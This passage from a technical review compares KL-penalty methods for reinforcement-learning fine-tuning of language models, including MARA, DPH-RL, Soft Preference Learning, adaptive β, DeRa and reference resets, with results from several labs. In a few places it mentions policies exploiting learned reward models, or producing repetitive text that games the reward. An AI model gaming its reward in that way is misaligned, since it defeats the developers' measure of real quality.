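Sinha and colleagues call such collapse unavoidable when a policy is trained to maximise expected return, but their theorem doesn't include a KL term. With the penalty added, the optimum keeps the odds at 15 to 1. So the penalty does protect diversity here, provided it is strong enough to take effect before training ends. Sinha and colleagues propose a different remedy, which divides each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group of samples. On a small grid with four equally good regions, GRPO converged on one, while the modified version found all four.

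### Rescaling the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward so that the optimum itself is varied. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good answer and picks an anchor z, the good answer that the reference policy finds most probable. Answers below the threshold keep their rewards. Every good answer y gets the new reward

r(z) + β·[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].

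The bonus is larger for answers that are less likely under the reference policy. Putting this reward into the formula for π* cancels π_ref(y), so every good answer has the same probability under π*. In the maths example, the rare correct answer gets an extra reward of 0.1·ln 15 = 0.27, which makes it exactly as probable as the common one.

Above the threshold, the method also cancels the penalty's preference for text that is likely under the reference policy. If a flawed reward model scores a strange response above the threshold, the response gets a bonus for being unlikely under that policy. Longer responses also tend to get larger bonuses, since each extra token lowers their probability. The method therefore depends more on the accuracy of the reward than ordinary KL regularisation does.

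In their first test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. Across several values of β, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the original model preferred. Any run that settled on 2 had moved against the original model's odds. The optimal policy π* never does this when rewards are equal, so its shape can't fully explain why runs settled on one answer. With MARA, many runs gave both answers about equally often. At the same reward, MARA's checkpoints gave more varied answers under either direction of KL.

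They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests with a learned reward model, and used a separate reward model to score the answers on a held-out test set. In the table, RLOO is a policy-gradient method that compares each response with the average of the others in its group.

| | Training reward | Separate reward model | Distinct word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
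|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

RLOO and both versions of MARA have nearly the same training reward, so their diversity can be compared at roughly matched reward. MARA with forward KL produced a larger number of distinct kinds of answer than RLOO, and the difference was about twice its uncertainty. The smaller gain with reverse KL could be due to chance. Neither version restored the variety of meaning that the model had before training. Training increased the variety of wording but reduced the variety of meaning, so someone measuring only word sequences would have concluded that diversity had improved.

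In a drug-discovery task, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-reward molecules than the standard method, although some of these gains were within the variation between runs. Broader measures of structural variety showed no consistent gain.

### Does the direction of KL protect pass@k?

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, take the opposite view on the direction of the KL. In RLVR, pass@1 often rises while pass@k falls, which they attribute to using either reverse KL or no divergence term. Their method, Diversity-Preserving Hybrid RL (DPH-RL), uses mass-covering divergences such as forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. It improved both pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics and on generating database queries, and prevented the model from losing skills on other tasks.

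DPH-RL calculates the divergence using responses sampled from the initial policy before training. With forward KL, minimising the penalty raises the probability of those responses. Li and colleagues call this a "rehearsal mechanism".

Rehearsal on responses from the initial policy could protect a rare correct answer, even though forward KL doesn't change the odds between equally rewarded answers at the optimum. Suppose training has cut the rare answer's probability from 1% to 0.01%. A thousand responses from the initial policy will contain about ten examples of it, but a thousand from the current policy will usually contain none, so a penalty estimated from the current policy's responses gives no direct push to restore it. Using k3 in the loss doesn't provide the same rehearsal, because it has a forward-KL gradient only at prefixes that the current policy visits.

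Keeping rare methods also matters for problems outside the training set. If two methods both work on most training problems, the model can lose one without doing worse on those problems, but pass@k falls on any new problem that only the lost method can solve.

The two papers' results are compatible in one respect, because the papers have different goals. Li and colleagues want the policy to keep solutions it already had, and forward KL can do that while leaving those solutions rare. GX-Chen and colleagues want all good solutions to become common, which neither direction of KL achieves without changing the reward.

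Their explanations do conflict. Li and colleagues claim that reverse KL speeds up the loss of diversity by narrowing the policy. The formula for π* contradicts this when rewards are equal, since the reverse-KL penalty keeps correct answers at their reference odds, while training on reward alone drives their probabilities apart. GX-Chen and colleagues also found that an ordinary forward-KL penalty did not prevent collapse in the task with answers 1 and 2, so switching from reverse to forward KL isn't always enough. DPH-RL changes both the divergence and the source of the samples, so its gains are evidence for the whole method. Separating the two causes would require testing reverse KL with samples from the initial policy too.

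### Splitting the penalty in two

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, keep reverse KL but separate its two parts:

KL(π_θ‖π_ref) = H(π_θ, π_ref) − H(π_θ).

H(π_θ) is the policy's entropy. H(π_θ, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref over the policy's responses, which is large when the policy writes text that the reference policy finds unlikely. The ordinary penalty gives both parts the same coefficient. Soft Preference Learning (SPL) gives the entropy its own coefficient, α, and maximises

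E[r] + α·H(π_θ) − β·H(π_θ, π_ref).

The optimum is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α)·exp(r(y)/α), which becomes the usual π* when α = β. SPL also has a version of the DPO loss, which allows training on fixed comparisons.

Slocum and colleagues motivate the change with the case where people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% the other, the Bradley–Terry odds are 4 to 1. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, ordinary RLHF and DPO raise those odds to the tenth power, so the majority's answer gets 99.9999% of the probability. With α = 1, SPL keeps the odds at 4 to 1. An ordinary penalty with β = 1 would too, but it would also strengthen the pull towards the reference policy.

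SPL can change the odds between equally rewarded answers, which no value of β can do alone. In the maths example, α = 0.2 and β = 0.1 would reduce the odds of the common answer over the rare one from 15:1 to √15:1, or about 3.9:1. The common, rare and wrong answers would have probabilities of 78%, 20% and 1%.

The ratio α/β acts like a sampling temperature applied to whole responses. Raising the ordinary per-token temperature flattens every next-token distribution, including those where only one token makes sense. In a 200-token response, raising the chance of a nonsensical token from 0.1% to 1% at each position reduces the chance that the response contains none from 82% to 13%.

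Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on helpful and harmless dialogue, with β = 0.1 and α/β between 1 and 11. They plotted each of three measures of diversity against each of three measures of quality to compare the methods at equal quality. SPL did better than DPO with ordinary temperature on all nine plots. On six, it also did better than DPO with sampling rules that exclude unlikely tokens.

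SPL's responses got worse at high values of α/β but did not become mostly nonsensical, even when the ratio was 11. Under the formula, flattening π_ref that strongly would move most of its probability to the vast number of incoherent strings. The trained model was probably far from this theoretical optimum, because the DPO-style loss controls only responses in the data. The experiments therefore support SPL as a practical method more than they confirm its theory.

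A separate test measured how much repeated sampling helps on mathematics problems. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On hard school-level problems, SPL did 10% better than DPO when both had 128 attempts, and it matched DPO's 128-attempt result with only 84. One reason is that 30% to 40% of DPO's 128 final answers repeated earlier ones.

### What the level of the penalty changes

A policy can keep nearly all its token entropy while its answers converge on one idea. Suppose a policy first chooses between two ideas with equal probability, then makes 100 independent choices between equally likely synonyms. Each choice contributes ln 2 = 0.69 nats of entropy, for a total of about 70. If training makes the policy always choose the same idea, its answers differ only in wording, but the entropy falls by just 1%.

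A per-token reverse-KL penalty would barely change, because the policy diverges at only one of 101 positions. A sequence-level penalty wouldn't penalise this change any more heavily, because the total divergence is still 0.69 nats, the same as for always using one synonym from a single pair. Both penalties depend only on probabilities, not on whether a choice changes the meaning.

Whether the penalty is sequence-level or per-token matters when some ideas require the policy to change more at later tokens than others do. In a variant of the two-token model, A always leads to a correct answer, but after B only C is correct. The reference policy still gives the options at each token equal probability, and β = 0.5.

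| | A (correct) | BC (correct) | BD (wrong) | Odds of A to BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 2.00 |
| Per-token penalty | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 1.44 |

The rule that equally rewarded answers keep their reference odds holds only under the sequence-level penalty. The per-token penalty on choosing B leaves out the later divergence needed to favour C, so BC becomes more common relative to A. Here that makes the correct answers more evenly balanced. If the reference policy had chosen A only 20% of the time, BC would already have been twice as common as A, and the per-token penalty would have widened the gap to 2.8 to 1. A per-token penalty can therefore increase or reduce variety among whole answers, depending on which answers were common under the reference policy.

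None of the experiments described here isolates this effect. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) measures token-level diversity separately from the diversity of complete outputs and reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently, but it compares stages of training, not forms of the penalty. Slocum and colleagues compare diversity at the two levels, but their token-level method is a sampling temperature, which leaves the trained policy unchanged. Shah and colleagues' entropy results compare k1 in the reward with k3 in the loss, which also differ in direction. Comparing k1 in the reward with k2 in the loss would isolate the effect if the test used β values that give equal reward and measured both token entropy and the number of distinct ideas.

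## How strong should the penalty be, and when is it left out?

No value of β suits every task, because the best one depends on the reward, the length of the responses and the way the code normalises both. Developers fix β in advance, adjust it during training, or try several values and compare the results. Many recent recipes for reasoning models leave the penalty out. Omitting it is well justified when a reliable checker scores the answers, but much less so when a learned model does.

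### Steering towards a target divergence

A fixed β is the simplest choice, but Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they chose a target KL instead and let a controller adjust β after each batch:

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

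new β = β·(1 + 0.1·e)

Suppose the target is 6 nats, β is 0.1 and the measured KL is 9 nats. The error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.102. If the KL were 5.7 nats, the error would be −0.05 and β would fall to 0.0995.

β can change by at most 2% per update, so it takes about 35 updates to double. If the policy's KL stays well above the target for 100 updates, β grows about sevenfold, and it needs roughly as many updates to come back down. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a failure of this general kind. PPO with an adaptive controller started at β = 0.05, and its reward began to fall partway through training. The paper attributes this to the policy having moved so far that the KL term outweighed the reward. PPO without KL control reached a higher reward at a much higher KL, though some of that reward may have been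 over-optimisation.

With a controller, someone still has to choose the target divergence. According to Lambert, developers have mostly gone back to a small fixed β or dropped the penalty.

### Comparing several values

In a sweep, developers train one policy for each of several values of β and compare the policies on a measure other than the training reward, because the training reward would usually favour the weakest penalty. They can also use the KL divergence to rule out bad runs. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) describes a search over starting coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4 that discarded any run with a final KL above 20, because runs with higher KL had tended to produce repetitive text that exploited the reward.

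Each value in a sweep costs a training run. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, avoid this by mixing two models as they generate text. Their method, DeRa, starts from the formula for π*. Dividing β by a number λ raises the factor exp(r/β) to the power λ, and that factor is proportional to π*/π_ref. The optimum for β/λ is therefore proportional to

π_ref(y|x)·(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^λ.

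Setting λ = 0 gives the reference policy, and λ = 1 gives the trained policy. Values above 1 approximate the effect of a weaker penalty. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the optimum at β = 1 had probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Setting λ = 4 changes these to 0.002, 0.052 and 0.946, which is the optimum at β = 0.25.

Normalising this expression would require a sum over every response, so DeRa mixes the models one token at a time. It multiplies the trained model's logits by λ and the reference model's by 1 − λ, then adds them. This is an approximation, because the right odds for an early token depend on the value of the later tokens at the new β. For example, in the two-token model where only BC earns a reward, applying λ = 0.5 to the policy that is optimal at β = 0.5 should reproduce the optimal policy at β = 1, which gives B a probability of 0.65, but DeRa gives it 0.67.

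Liu and colleagues tested DeRa on Reddit summaries with a T5-Large model trained at β = 0.1. They used DeRa to imitate β values from 0.2 down to 0.01, retrained a model at each value for comparison, and used a larger model to judge summaries of 1,000 posts. The DeRa and retrained models had similar win rates, and both sets of results showed that a β below 0.1 could give better summaries.

Large values of λ can degrade the text. In a separate task, a model had to rewrite lists of arguments without adding content. It did this well at λ = 2, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters. DeRa also doubles the time and memory needed for generation. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest using it to find promising values of β and retraining only at those.

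### Why published values are hard to compare

The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, so a value that works in one project may be far too strong or too weak in another. Ziegler and colleagues fixed that scale by normalising their reward to a variance of 1 on the reference policy's samples.

GRPO makes the comparison harder still because it divides the reward by its standard deviation within each group. DeepSeek did this for R1 but only subtracted the group's average for the later V3.2, so the same β would mean different things in the two reports.

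Response length matters too. When the code deducts the total log-ratio from the reward, long answers need a much smaller β than short ones.

A per-token penalty in the loss acts at each token rather than setting that total against the reward. It adds a push of β times the estimator's multiplier to the reward's push, which is typically around 1 in GRPO. With β = 0.001, if the policy makes a token 1,000 times more probable than the reference does, k3 pushes back with a strength of only 0.001. Such a penalty hardly restrains tokens that consistently help to earn the reward. It has more influence on tokens whose effect on the reward averages out to zero, and whose probabilities would otherwise drift at random.

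### What laboratories report

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) keep a small penalty. *DAPO* (ByteDance and academic partners, 2025), *MiMo* (2025), *Olmo 3* (2025) and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) train reasoning models without one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by subject.

| Report | β | Details and stated reasons |
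|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.001 | Replaces the reference with the current policy every 400 steps |
| *DAPO* | None | Long reasoning moves far from the initial model anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary |
| *MiMo* | None | Frees the policy to improve without making training unstable |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 0.0001 | Keeps entropy up and training stable; resets the reference when progress stops |
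| *Olmo 3* | None | Allows freer updates without over-optimisation or instability |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Varies by domain | A weak penalty or none can work better in subjects such as mathematics |
| *Aryabhata 2* | None | The policy and reference together did not fit in the memory of two GPUs |

DeepSeek-V3.2's penalty also uses a corrected form of k3. Its developers multiply k3 by π_θ/π_old, the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the older policy that generated the response. As the earlier analysis of GRPO and PPO showed, differentiating this product gives a reverse-KL gradient instead of k3's forward-KL one.

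The correction matters most for tokens whose probability has fallen far below the reference's. If a token is 1,000 times less probable than under the reference, ordinary k3 multiplies the gradient of its log-probability by −999. Even at β = 0.001, the resulting penalty term is about as strong as a typical reward. The corrected form multiplies the gradient by −6.9 when the response comes from the current policy. The DeepSeek team blames the large multipliers for noisy updates and unstable training. The team calls the corrected gradient unbiased, which is true for the divergence at a single token but not for sequence KL.

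The trend in 2026 is to leave the penalty out. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it so that the model would improve faster, and that the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. He also gives an example of why a library's default is poor evidence of practice. The open-instruct training library sets β to 0.05 by default, but the healthy run he shows from its logs, for an OLMo 2 model, used β = 0.

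### Resetting the reference

Replacing the reference during training lets the policy keep moving while the penalty limits how fast it moves, much like the moving-average reference described earlier. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence comes to dominate the objective. ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning) therefore periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy.

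The formula for π* shows how much resets weaken the penalty. If each round of training reaches its optimum before the reset, each round multiplies the previous policy's probabilities by exp(r/β), starting from the original reference. After n rounds, the policy is the same as after a single round at β/n. In the example with A, B and C, four rounds at β = 1 give C a probability of 0.946, just as one round at β = 0.25 does. If the reward for C is a mistake, the four rounds therefore protect against it no better than one round at β = 0.25.

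DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, went through 10,400 steps, with a new reference model every 400. If each of these 26 rounds reached its optimum, using a KL coefficient of 0.001 in every round would be equivalent to a single round with a coefficient of about 0.00004. Real training doesn't reach the optimum in each round, so this figure only indicates the scale.

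NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* suggests that resetting the reference model can help. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science and puzzles. When they extended the first run, the model's score on programming problems dropped sharply. They reset the reference and continued with the same settings, and the validation scores kept improving. But each reset also cleared the optimiser's record of past gradients, so the new reference may not explain all of the improvement.

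### The case for leaving the penalty out

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) ran an early test with ordinary RLHF in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization of RLHF*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, in this case about 0.2% of the model's parameters. Language models then compared its responses with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

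| Penalty, β = 0.02 | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 48.2% |
| k1 | 46.7% |
| k1, with negative values set to zero | 47.5% |
| k2 | 47.1% |
| k3 | 49.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 49.8% |

Removing the penalty did no harm here, but this may be because of LoRA. Sun and colleagues suggest that freezing most of the weights already keeps the model close to its starting point. They lacked the computing power to test full fine-tuning. Training also lasted only 100 steps. Putting k3 in the reward worked well here too, although it made training collapse in Shah and colleagues' later experiments. The good result may have the same causes, along with a lower β.

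The best argument for leaving out the KL penalty when training reasoning models is that a checker is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. The DeepSeek team avoided learned reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training.

The DAPO team argues that the policy has to move far from the initial model to learn long reasoning. This makes sense when training starts from a base model that seldom writes long chains of reasoning. The NVIDIA team replies that the argument applies less well to its own model, which could already reason coherently before reinforcement learning.

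DAPO's results don't show whether removing the KL penalty helps. The system raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30% with basic GRPO to 50%. The paper attributes this gain step by step to changes such as loosening the upper limit on updates and removing prompts with uniform results, but removing the KL penalty is not one of them.

Saving memory is a practical reason to leave out the penalty, unrelated to the quality of the result. At two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter reference model takes 64 gigabytes. Training the policy commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so the reference adds about an eighth to that. The saving is decisive only when memory is nearly full, as it was for *Aryabhata 2*. With LoRA, the reference needs no second copy of the model, because switching off the trained additions recovers the original.

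### The case for keeping it

Checkers can miss things that people care about, and a very weak KL penalty is a poor remedy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to solve hard problems, but it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which a check of the final answer could not detect. The small penalty with its changing reference did not prevent this, and the developers later added a reward for staying in one language. In NVIDIA's third run, responses suddenly grew longer because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop, and the team again changed the reward.

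The argument for a penalty is stronger when part of the reward is learned. DeepSeek-R1's last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, but the team used rewards from preference models only in the final 400 because longer training on them risked reward hacking. This was in effect early stopping, which worked as well as a KL penalty for the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Current systems increasingly mix rule-based and learned rewards. The DeepSeek-V3.2 team scored reasoning with rules and general tasks with a generative reward model. This mix is a good reason to vary β by domain.

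Training on a new task can also make a model lose old abilities. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) in which this forgetting closely tracked the model's KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, and the relationship explained 96% of the variation. That makes KL worth monitoring, but it doesn't show that a penalty would prevent forgetting. The same work found that reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to the original model even without a penalty, because it learns from the policy's own responses.

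The evidence on stability is mixed. The NVIDIA team found that entropy fell sharply without a penalty and that β = 0.0001 reduced the problem. DAPO's looser upper limit and an adaptive entropy bonus also helped, and the final recipe combined the penalty with DAPO's limit. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed at β = 0 when the reward was sparse and arrived only at the end. That experiment trained small models from scratch, and its penalty measured divergence from the policy that had just generated the responses, not from a fixed reference.

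The difference between drift from the starting model and drift from the sampling policy explains much of current practice. When responses come from an outdated policy, or when the generation and training software compute slightly different probabilities, the updates are based on the wrong distribution. A penalty towards the starting model addresses this only indirectly. The DeepSeek-V3.2 team instead ignores low-scoring responses if the current policy has moved too far from the one that generated them. Lambert says that, for agents that use tools over many turns, drift from the sampling policy now causes more trouble than drift from the starting model. His team saw no instability in its terminal agent below five turns, but instability grew after ten.

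### Relaxing the penalty on selected tokens

Developers can also keep the penalty but weaken it on tokens where the policy needs to explore. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, the arithmetic experiment mentioned earlier, Vassoyan and colleagues weakened it on critical tokens, where the model is uncertain and a mistake makes the answer wrong. Archer (2025), a method for RLVR, applies a weaker penalty and looser clipping to high-entropy tokens, which often mark a choice between lines of reasoning. It applies a stronger penalty and tighter clipping to low-entropy tokens to protect factual knowledge.

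An ordinary reverse-KL penalty already partly distinguishes between tokens where the reference model is uncertain and tokens where it is confident. Always choosing the same one of two options gives a KL divergence of 0.69 nats if the reference assigns that option a probability of 0.5, but 4.6 nats if it assigns 0.01. Relaxing the penalty at uncertain tokens therefore removes a fairly small penalty, which at β = 0.001 would be tiny compared with the reward. Selective penalties are more useful at larger β, where a developer wants to protect existing knowledge and a uniform penalty would also hold back the search for new solutions.
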